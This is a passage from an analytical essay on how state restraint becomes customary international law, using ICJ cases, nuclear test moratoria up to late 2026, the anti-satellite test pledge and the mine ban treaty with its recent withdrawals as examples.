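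They cited about fifteen boundaries that states had drawn, or planned to draw, in this way. The Court found that more than half of the states concerned had joined the convention or soon did, so they were presumably applying it. The others might have chosen equidistance for convenience, and the judges saw "not a shred of evidence" that they had felt bound to. Repetition could not make up for the missing evidence, because states follow many rules of ceremony and protocol almost without exception, out of courtesy or tradition, without thinking that the law requires it.

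The convention had been in force for less than five years, but the International Court of Justice did not rule out a customary rule for that reason. A short period can be enough if state practice during that time has been "both extensive and virtually uniform" and has shown that states recognise a legal obligation. That practice must include the states the rule specially affects. For a rule about shipping, these would include countries with coasts and merchant fleets. The test therefore sets no minimum number of years, and fifty years without the use of nuclear weapons are not enough on their own to meet it.

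Nicaragua brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters early in 1984. Customary law forbids both the use of force and intervention in another state's affairs, but states had broken both rules many times, so the court had to explain how the rules could still be law.

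The Court required only that states generally follow a rule and treat departures from it as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. If a government breaks a recognised rule but appeals to an exception within it, the appeal confirms the rule, even if the excuse is bad. The United States said that it was defending El Salvador and its neighbours against armed attack. The Court rejected this, partly because Nicaragua was accused of sending weapons to rebels, which is not an armed attack. But by claiming self-defence, the United States had accepted that force needs a legal justification. The International Law Commission takes the same view of a state that denies the breach altogether, as Syria did over its use of gas.

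The International Court of Justice set two limits on this reasoning, so breaches can still weaken a rule. First, declarations of support are not enough unless practice generally matches them, so excuses cannot save a rule that hardly anyone keeps. Second, a state can claim a new right. American officials had complained publicly about Nicaragua's ideology and its level of armaments, but they never claimed that the law entitled them to help rebels in a good cause. If they had, and other states had accepted the claim in principle, custom might have begun to change.

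### Fifty years of non-use

Some governments objected to the word "permitted" in the Assembly's question. They argued that states may do whatever no rule forbids, citing another passage of the *Lotus* judgment, which held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. The International Court of Justice found that it didn't need to settle this, because the nuclear powers taking part accepted, or did not dispute, that the laws of war limited what they could do with nuclear weapons.

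The judges found no general ban in any treaty. States had never understood the treaties on poison and gas to cover nuclear weapons, and they had outlawed biological and chemical weapons through a separate convention for each. The Court thought the treaties restricting nuclear testing, possession and deployment might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one.

Even the promises not to use nuclear weapons in particular regions had exceptions. When the five recognised nuclear powers joined the protocol protecting Latin America's nuclear-free zone, Britain and the United States said they might reconsider their promise if a member of the zone attacked them with a nuclear state's support. France reserved its right of self-defence. None of the zone's members objected. The Court cited both the reservations and the lack of objections, which seems fair, since the members stood to lose most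 from the exceptions and had good reason to object.

Governments that believed nuclear use illegal argued from custom, saying that consistent non-use since 1945 expressed *opinio juris* on the part of the states that had the weapons. The nuclear powers and some of their allies replied that they had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence if an armed attack threatened their vital security interests, and that deterrence depended on that right. They said the weapons had gone unused because the circumstances that might justify using them had fortunately not arisen, not because of any existing or emerging custom.

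Their reply has the same form as the answer to France in the *Lotus* case. It is not quite right as history, since worry about foreign opinion also held American leaders back. But those leaders worried about condemnation and losing allies, not about a legal duty. The documents that best support a nuclear taboo therefore do little to show *opinio juris*.

The International Court of Justice declined to judge the policy of deterrence. It found states "profoundly divided" over whether fifty years of non-use expressed a legal belief, so it could not find that such a belief existed. The *Nicaragua* test, which looks at whether states deny or excuse apparent breaches, was little help because no government had used the bomb since 1945. For decades, nuclear states had openly claimed a right to use it in some cases.

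Supporters of a ban also cited the General Assembly's many resolutions against nuclear use. Such resolutions do not bind states, but they can be evidence of what states believe the law to be, and the judges in the *Nicaragua* case had relied on one about the use of force. But several of the nuclear resolutions had passed with many votes against and many abstentions. The Court also noted that in the first of them, in 1961, the Assembly had argued that nuclear weapons violated general principles of the laws of war, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban already existed. Each year the Assembly also asked states to negotiate a convention against nuclear use. The judges took this as a sign that a large part of the world wanted a ban, and described a "nascent" *opinio juris* in tension with continued support for deterrence.

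### The vote on extreme self-defence

The International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaty nor custom contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such. It also found, unanimously, that nothing in international law specifically authorises their use. Their legality therefore depended on the general laws of war, which forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering.

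Britain argued that some nuclear attacks could meet these requirements, such as a low-yield strike on warships at sea or on troops in a thinly populated area. The judges replied that no government had specified when such a strike would be justified, or shown that it would not lead to the use of larger weapons. They thought nuclear use "scarcely reconcilable" with the laws of war but could not conclude that every use would break them. They also had to consider each state's right to survive.

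The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the laws of war, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with his casting vote.

The seven opponents disagreed about whether a comprehensive ban already existed. Three of them, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the finding that there was none, while the other four had supported it. The tie was therefore not a split between seven judges for a ban and seven against. All the judges agreed that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

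An advisory opinion gives legal advice to the body that requested it and does not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case. The 1996 opinion also does not refute the idea of a nuclear taboo, because states can share a strong norm while disagreeing about whether it is law. That reasonably describes the situation in 1996.

### The circularity objection

Legal theorists have long suspected that *opinio juris* makes it impossible to explain how a customary rule begins. The objection runs as follows.

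1. A practice becomes a customary rule only when states follow it in the belief that the law already requires it.
2. Until the practice has become a rule, the law does not require it.
3. Any state that holds this belief before the rule exists is therefore mistaken.
4. So a new customary rule can arise only if enough states make the same mistake, and if every government understood the law correctly there would never be any new custom.

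The conclusion follows from the premises, and the Court's wording in the *North Sea* judgment supports the first premise. There, the Court asked for evidence that states believed an existing rule of law required the practice.

One reply is that the test is meant to help judges recognise a rule, not to explain how rules arise. A dictionary editor can establish that English speakers use a word in a certain sense, and treat that sense as correct, without explaining what the first person to use it had in mind. The International Law Commission's conclusions likewise do not try to describe systematically how customary rules emerge. On this view, courts can still use the test, but it doesn't explain how restraint turns into law.

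A better reply rejects the first premise, because the Statute speaks of practice "accepted" as law, and a state can accept a proposed rule without believing that it is already law. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States had jurisdiction over the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts. No settled rule gave coastal states such a right, but other governments made similar claims instead of protesting. By 1958 the negotiators of the Geneva convention regarded the basic right as existing or emerging custom, and the International Court of Justice later credited Truman's proclamation with setting out the law in this field. The proclamation was a claim that became law through other states' response, rather than a mistake about existing law.

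This account works less well for restraint. When a government claims part of the seabed, its neighbours are forced to respond, but quietly leaving a weapon in storage gives them no claim to accept. A government that wants its restraint to contribute to a legal ban has to say publicly that it considers itself bound, or protest when others use the weapon.

One can also require a weaker belief. The full Latin phrase is *opinio juris sive necessitatis*, roughly a belief in law or in necessity. The first states to follow a practice might believe only that it is necessary and ought to be law, which can be true before any rule exists. But it is hard to say when a practice that ought to be law has become law. In 1996 most of the General Assembly thought that nuclear use ought to be illegal, and the Court did not regard that as enough.

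### States that object from the start

A customary rule normally binds every state, including those that played no part in making it. The main exception is the persistent objector. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a state that objects to a rule while it is still forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting. The state must object clearly and make its objection known to other states. A state that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound.

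The standard example is a 1951 dispute between Britain and Norway over fishing waters. Britain argued that custom allowed a country to enclose a bay only if the line across its mouth was no longer than ten miles. The Court found that states' practice varied too much to establish such a rule. It added that the rule would not have applied to Norway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

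A customary rule may still form if one or two states object, leaving them exempt. But if many states object, including those best able to do what the rule would forbid, there may be no general practice and so no rule for anyone. In 1996, opposition from the nuclear powers and their allies had helped prevent a ban from forming, so they did not need an exemption. They have kept objecting since. When other states adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. If a customary ban ever did emerge, that statement would help them argue that it did not bind them.

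Lawyers generally agree that a state cannot exempt itself by objecting to a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that allow no exceptions. The exemption also favors states that plan ahead. A country that cannot yet build a weapon has little reason to object while others develop a rule against it, but if it stays silent, it may be bound by that rule by the time it can build one.

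A persistent objector can free-ride only if it keeps publicly defending a practice that most other governments condemn. A change of government or a wish for better relations may end the objection, and the exemption with it.

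## Nuclear and anti-satellite tests: restraint by announced moratorium

The nuclear powers still claim the right to use nuclear weapons in war, but they have stopped openly testing them. They stopped mainly by moratorium, an announced halt that a government can usually revoke and often makes conditional on what others do. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than a dozen in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The last was North Korea's, on 3 September 2017. A 1996 treaty would ban all such explosions, but it has never entered into force.

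### The halt of 1958 and its collapse

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, offered to stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. All three then rushed through tests in the seven months before the halt began (CNA, *Working with the Adversary*, 2023).

The halt was meant to give negotiators in Geneva time to agree on a permanent ban, but they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its stock of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Meanwhile the halt continued from one short deadline to the next. When the United States extended its own halt by two months in 1959, the Soviet Union replied that it would not test until another country did. *Time* magazine wrote that Washington now had to continue the halt or risk "the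 propaganda loss of starting first".

So less than a year after the tests had stopped, being the first to resume already had a disadvantage. Little else kept the moratorium in place. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that December, Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing and promised only to announce it beforehand. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. When Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to resume testing because they thought the moratorium was delaying new weapons, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

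The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after preparing in secret, and the United States followed two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever, at about 50 megatons. Kennedy said the following March that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Each side had stopped testing on the understanding that the other would too, so the halt ended for both when one resumed. Both still had a great deal to learn from testing, which gave them little reason to hold back once the other had tested.

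Public alarm about fallout pushed the three governments back to negotiation. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed underground tests because they still could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. The National Security Archive points out that the treaty reduced fallout but made underground testing routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, credits the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

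France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the World Court. In 1974 the judges found that French leaders had publicly promised to end atmospheric tests, and that these promises legally bound France even though it had made no agreement with anyone. An announcement can therefore create a legal duty if a government means to bind itself. Governments announcing later moratoria mostly avoided such a duty by calling them temporary or attaching conditions.

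### From separate halts to a treaty

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. Protests in Kazakhstan closed the main Soviet test site in August 1991, and that October Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt, which Russia later extended. France suspended its tests in April 1992. The last American test took place in September 1992, and Congress then imposed a moratorium that President George H. W. Bush signed into law. Britain had to stop as well because it used the American site in Nevada.

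China kept testing, and in 1995 France announced that it needed a final series before it could accept a permanent ban. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) describes how both decisions strained the negotiations. France carried out six of the eight explosions it had planned in Polynesia, amid riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine. China tested for the last time in July 1996 and declared a moratorium. By then, even governments that wanted more tests presented them as their last, which Eisenhower had felt no need to do.

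The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, above or below ground. India blocked the required consensus at the Geneva conference that negotiated the treaty, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes this unusual route. By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it (Gungor, 2026).

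The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named states, which had nuclear technology when it was negotiated, must all ratify it first. Nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Because any one of the nine can block it, the treaty may never take effect, even though almost every country supports it.

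Signing still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly stated that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) explains that the Council took note of their statement in a resolution supporting the ban. But the duty ends if a signatory makes clear that it won't join. The first Trump administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification, so American lawyers could argue that the duty no longer applies to the United States.

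### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own before the end of the month. The Security Council condemned the tests, the United States and Japan imposed sanctions, and both countries soon announced their own moratoria. Neither has tested again, even though the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan, and in 2008 opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which still had not signed the treaty.

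North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. After each test, the Security Council, including China and Russia, condemned it and imposed or tightened sanctions. North Korea continued until it had tested what it described as a hydrogen bomb, then announced a halt in April 2018, shortly before Kim Jong Un met Trump. Kim said at the start of 2020 that he no longer felt bound by the halt, but North Korea has not conducted another nuclear test. Condemnation did not stop a government determined to get the bomb, but it kept North Korea's tests from becoming a precedent that others could cite.

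The biggest difference from 1961 was how the major powers responded. Under a 1992 American law, the ban on testing would lapse if any foreign state tested after September 1996. India did so in 1998. Successive presidents kept the moratorium anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

Self-interest explains part of this restraint. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, against China's 45. It also built a programme to check its weapons through computer simulation and laboratory work, without exploding them, and in 2024 the official in charge said there were no technical reasons to test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that a return to testing would mainly help Russia and China catch up. American restraint therefore protects the country's lead. China had more to learn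 from further tests, so its restraint is better evidence of a norm, provided it has really stopped testing.

### What the monitoring network can detect

Judging whether China has held back depends partly on what outsiders can detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which prepares for the treaty's entry into force, already runs a worldwide monitoring network from Vienna. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were operating (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations measure ground waves, underwater stations listen to the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear if enough of them escape.

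The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. It was designed to detect an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, and it can now detect one of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Chernenko of the Russian newspaper Kommersant that this threshold would probably fall further but would never get close to zero.

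The detection limit is much lower at some test sites. Seismologists may be able to recognise a new explosion of a few tonnes by using records of earlier explosions at the same site as templates. But a tester can also hide an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock to the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) cites a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study, which found that this technique, known as decoupling, had reduced the apparent size of one test in salt by a factor of 70. The study's estimate for hard rock, like that at China's test site, was a factor of 20 to 40, so an explosion of 400 tonnes might look like one of 10 to 20. Decoupling is risky because the tester would struggle to predict the reduction.

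The treaty provides for inspectors to visit the site in doubtful cases, but they cannot do so until it enters into force. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes a November 2026 exercise in which about 250 experts, some of them Russian, practised such an inspection in the Namibian desert. The network can rule out a secret programme of large tests, but nobody yet has the authority to settle disputes about very small ones.

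### The meaning of zero

Governments may also disagree about what counts as a test. The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one. In a nuclear chain reaction, atoms split and release particles that split other atoms. The reaction is subcritical if each round of splitting is smaller than the last, so that it dies out, and supercritical if each round is larger, so that it grows until the material blows itself apart. The United States, Britain and France interpret the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which forbids even the smallest supercritical test but allows subcritical experiments. The United States carried out 34 subcritical experiments between 1992 and May 2024.

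Hydronuclear experiments are just above the line, and can release less energy than the conventional explosives that set them off. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that all five recognised nuclear powers understand the treaty to forbid these too, but the Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies report that Russia and China may think them permissible. The difference matters because no seismic network could detect an experiment this small. A government accused of conducting one cannot easily disprove it, and may believe it has kept its word even if the accusation is true.

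Since 2019 the US State Department has accused Russia of conducting nuclear experiments that exceeded zero yield. It has also expressed concern about China, but did not at first allege a definite violation.

### Threats and accusations, 2023 to 2026

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified. It promised not to test unless the United States did. The withdrawal weakened the treaty's legal standing, but Russia kept to the practice of not testing. A month later it completed the last of its 32 monitoring stations, and it still sends their data to the treaty's data centre in Vienna.

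On 29 October 2025 Trump posted that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Four days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would check the other parts of a weapon and were "not nuclear explosions" (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). On 5 November Vladimir Putin told officials to submit proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. A Kremlin spokesman said Putin had only asked whether Russia should begin preparing, though some news reports described his instruction as an order to prepare.

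American officials then argued that others had already broken the moratorium. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, used decoupling to hide it, and prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. The United States had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests.

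The seismic evidence is too thin to decide between them. The CTBTO at first announced that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and a Chinese ambassador cited this statement in his country's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, equivalent to far less than 500 tonnes of TNT, but could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or a natural earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. American officials may have secret intelligence that supports their case, but other governments cannot check it.

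Both sides appealed to the norm in their dispute. DiNanno cited the alleged concealment as proof that China knew it was breaking a commitment, and China urged the United States to renew its moratorium. Neither claimed that testing was acceptable in general. The "equal basis" standard still threatens the norm because it makes American restraint depend on what others do in secret. In February, a senior official said it meant matching Russia and China, not returning to the huge atmospheric explosions of the 1950s, Space War reported. If the United States carried out a tiny supercritical test on these grounds, it would abandon the strict meaning of zero that it had defended for thirty years.

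Advocates of testing consider the moratorium one-sided. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, cites a 1990s warning from a U.S. congressional committee that China might still be testing. If rivals learn from small explosions while the United States abstains, they benefit from its restraint without sharing it. But the alleged tests would be too small to teach China much about large warheads, and open American testing would free China to test at every size. Floyd has warned of a "domino effect" if any major power resumes testing.

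As of early December 2026, none has done so. The only large American explosion to attract attention, in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September, used chemical explosives to improve the detection of decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. In November a Russian envoy called on nuclear-armed states to observe their moratoria strictly and repeated that Russia would respond to any test, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. At a summit in Shenzhen the same month, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

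The world has now gone more than nine years without a confirmed nuclear test. Lendon's *Good news* reported that in January 2026 this gap passed the previous record, which ran from Pakistan's last test in 1998 to North Korea's first in 2006. The past year without a test is weak evidence of restraint, however, because the United States plans on needing 24 to 36 months to prepare a full underground test. Even a president determined to hold one could hardly have done so by now.

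### The anti-satellite pledge

The United States has tried to start a similar norm in space. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the country would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles launch from the Earth's surface or an aircraft and hit a satellite without first going into orbit. The collision scatters debris that can destroy other satellites, including the tester's own.

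Four countries have destroyed a satellite this way. The United States did it in 1985 and again in 2008, when it said it wanted to keep a failing satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. China destroyed an old weather satellite in 2007, creating more than 3,000 trackable fragments, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. India destroyed a satellite in 2019 at a low altitude, so most of the debris soon fell out of orbit. Russia's test in November 2021 created about 1,500 trackable fragments, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. Harris made the announcement five months later.

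Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France were among the countries that made the same pledge within a year. By 2024 at least 37 states had done so, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to join them, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that have carried out such tests, only the United States has given them up. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

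By Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold of a third of states, the vote looks like a norm cascade, but well under a third of states have made the pledge. Most of those that did had no anti-satellite missile to test, so they gave up little. The United States also gave up little, since it had already shown twice that its weapons worked. Russia and China complain that the pledge leaves the United States free to keep those weapons and use them in war. They prefer a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States has rejected on the grounds that it would be impossible to verify and would not cover ground-based missiles.

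The pledge is deliberately narrow. A country can still fire its missile at an empty point in space or attack a satellite with another satellite. But because the pledge covers only destructive missile tests, it avoids the arguments over zero yield. Radars in several countries would track the fragments within hours, so the tester could hardly deny the test.

No country destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after Russia's test. Three years is too short to show that the pledge has changed anyone's behaviour, because eleven years passed between the American interception of 2008 and India's test, before any country had made such a pledge.

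## Antipersonnel mines: a fast ban and its first withdrawals

Only four countries have shot down a satellite with a missile, but at least 51 have made antipersonnel mines, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. These mines explode when a person touches them or comes near. They are cheap, and in the early 1990s most armies regarded them as ordinary equipment. In December 1997, five years after the campaign began, 122 countries signed a treaty to give them up completely. No member left until 2025.

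### From campaign to treaty

Six organisations founded the campaign in October 1992, including a veterans' foundation, Human Rights Watch and groups that treated mine victims or cleared minefields. In the countries where they worked, mines kept farmers off their land long after the fighting stopped.

Existing law treated the mine as a legitimate weapon that soldiers could use well or badly. The campaign argued that the design itself was the problem, because nobody can aim a mine at a particular person, and it may kill a child decades after a soldier buried it. If that was right, better rules for laying mines would not help, and governments should not own them at all. The demand for a total ban was as simple as "no gas" and much simpler than the submarine rules of the 1930s.

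Governments usually discussed mines under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, where they decided by consensus, so any country that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. In May 1996 they agreed only on restrictions, such as requiring mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct after a time. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments that wanted a ban to write their own treaty and return to Ottawa to sign it the following year. Opponents could stay away from these talks but could not stop them. Egypt and Iran still complain that the treaty was negotiated outside the United Nations.

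By May 1997 about sixty governments supported a ban. That was roughly a third of all states, the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm cascade to begin. Britain and France, which both made mines, began to support the ban in the middle of that year. Both had just elected new governments, so domestic politics may have mattered as much as pressure from other states. Negotiators adopted the treaty in Oslo on 18 September, and governments signed it on 3 December.

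Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified the treaty that month, but they must mean that about 124 signed it. Signing announces an intention to join, while ratifying makes the treaty binding. When the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, only 44 of the signatories had ratified it. Another 89 ratified later, the last being the Marshall Islands in March 2025. The cascade of 1997 therefore consisted of public promises, which many governments took years to make binding. The treaty could still take effect quickly because ratification by any forty countries was enough, whereas the nuclear test ban requires ratifications from a fixed list of countries.

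### What members gave up

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must stop using, making and transferring antipersonnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. Unlike many parties to the Geneva Protocol on gas, they cannot attach reservations, so they may not use these mines even against an enemy that does.

The treaty has no standing inspectorate. The campaign's own researchers do most of the monitoring, using public records, news reports and governments' annual declarations.

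The best evidence that the ban changed behaviour is the destruction of stockpiles. Human Rights Watch (2026), which helped found the campaign and contributes to its annual survey, reports that by 2026, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 members reported having none. Thirty-six countries that once made mines had joined by 2025. Compliance was incomplete. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying stocks, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have mines.

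Sceptics object that many members gave up little. The figures partly support them. Around seventy members had no stockpile to destroy, and the Marshall Islands has no army. Other countries did give up working weapons and factories, but their armed forces may not have much minded losing old mines they no longer planned to use. Stockpile figures show that members kept their promise in peacetime, but not whether a member would keep it if it expected an invasion.

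Mine casualties fell from about 25,000 a year in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, according to a report by the German broadcaster DW carried by the Brazilian site Último Segundo. The first number is probably an estimate and the second a count of recorded cases, so the real fall may have been smaller. The count then rose to 6,279 in 2024 and at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020. Civilians made up about 84 per cent of the 2025 total.

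The latest rise in casualties is weak evidence of whether members are keeping the ban. The totals include casualties from other unexploded weapons, mines from earlier wars and armed groups' improvised mines. Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined, had half of all casualties in 2025. Syria's count rose by 587 as refugees returned to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government, while the worldwide total rose by 650. Myanmar's fell slightly, from 2,029 to 1,891, although its army still lays mines.

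A better measure is which governments lay new mines. The campaign's 2026 survey lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Ukraine, of which only Ukraine is a member. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodian troops of laying mines on the two countries' border that had maimed Thai soldiers. Both countries are members, and Thailand used a treaty procedure to demand an explanation through the UN secretary-general. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, and neither government defended the use of mines. A specialist who examined photographs of the mines thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

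### The states that stayed out

Most non-members also avoided openly attacking the ban. Every year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty, and from 1997 to 2022 no country voted against it. In 2024 the vote was 173 to 1, with Russia against and 14 countries abstaining. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. Egypt, Israel and Nepal stopped making mines even though they had not joined. More than a dozen countries voted for the resolution for several years before joining the treaty.

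The United States followed much of the treaty for nearly thirty years without joining it. President Clinton championed a ban early on but refused to sign the treaty, chiefly because of American plans for defending South Korea. The country had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992. In the decades after the treaty, it used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. It also made no new ones and spent more than any other country on clearing mines abroad.

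This restraint depended on who was president. In 2014 the Obama administration banned the production and acquisition of mines and said it was looking for a way to join the treaty, as Just Security reported. It also ruled out using them anywhere except Korea. Trump cancelled that limit in 2020, and the White House said the limit could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". When asked why the president would no longer set the policy, the Department of Defense compared mines with all other conventional weapons, although the campaign against mines had tried to stop them being treated as ordinary weapons.

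Biden restored the limits in 2022 and promised not to export mines except to help detect, remove or destroy them. He broke that promise in November 2024 by approving mines for Ukraine. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said the Ukrainians needed things that would slow the Russian advance (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). The administration agreed to a second delivery twelve days later despite widespread criticism, according to the Stimson Center.

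The second Trump administration went further. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of what is now the Department of War (2025), announced that the president had rescinded Biden's policy. Hegseth's interim rules let senior commanders use mines anywhere in the world in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". When the first Trump administration used the same words in 2020, a defence official said that war itself was exceptional. The rules still forbid mines that stay active indefinitely. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

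Hegseth defends these mines by arguing that they do not outlast the war. He thereby accepts half of the campaign's case, that buried mines should not kill civilians years later, but rejects the other half, that mines are indiscriminate. Soldiers and children alike can still set off a mine that works for only 30 days. Advocates of small, accurate nuclear weapons make an argument similar to Hegseth's.

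The United States may since have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, during its war with Iran. The 2026 survey, as quoted by Common Dreams (2026), cites images suggesting that American forces dropped them from the air in or near populated areas in March 2026. The White House refused to comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In the 1990s, American officials felt obliged to explain why they needed mines in Korea. The White House's silence could mean that officials now feel less pressure to explain themselves, but it could also be ordinary wartime secrecy.

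### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced the same intention two weeks later, but said the country faced no immediate military threat.

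The treaty allows a member to leave on six months' notice, unless it is at war when that period ends. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five had joined between 2003 and 2012, when war with Russia seemed remote and most of their allies were already members.

The armed forces of Finland, Latvia and Estonia had recently seen no need to leave the mine ban treaty. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces wrote that they did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical capability. In January 2024 Latvia's army advised against withdrawal. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said other weapons were far more efficient, mines did little against mechanised infantry, and guarding minefields around the clock would take too many soldiers in peacetime. In December 2024, three months before Estonia's defence minister recommended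 withdrawal, the country's military commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that Estonia could currently defend itself without leaving the treaty.

Finland reviewed the question but did not publish the review, so outsiders can't tell whether its officers changed their minds. Military need alone does not explain the timing, because Russia had been mining Ukraine heavily since February 2022. Ministers may have wanted to keep open an option that the army did not yet need, and may also have wanted to show Moscow and their own voters how seriously they took the danger.

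All five countries had regularly voted for the UN resolution supporting the ban, and all had condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to join the treaty "without delay". Less than six months later, Finland announced that it was leaving. Years of public support for the ban were a poor predictor of what these governments would do under threat.

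Some of the states that withdrew are now preparing to produce mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National (2026). Poland's planned purchase would equal more than a quarter of the mines that treaty members have destroyed since the 1990s. Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies. Latvia and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or buy mines.

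### Ukraine's suspension

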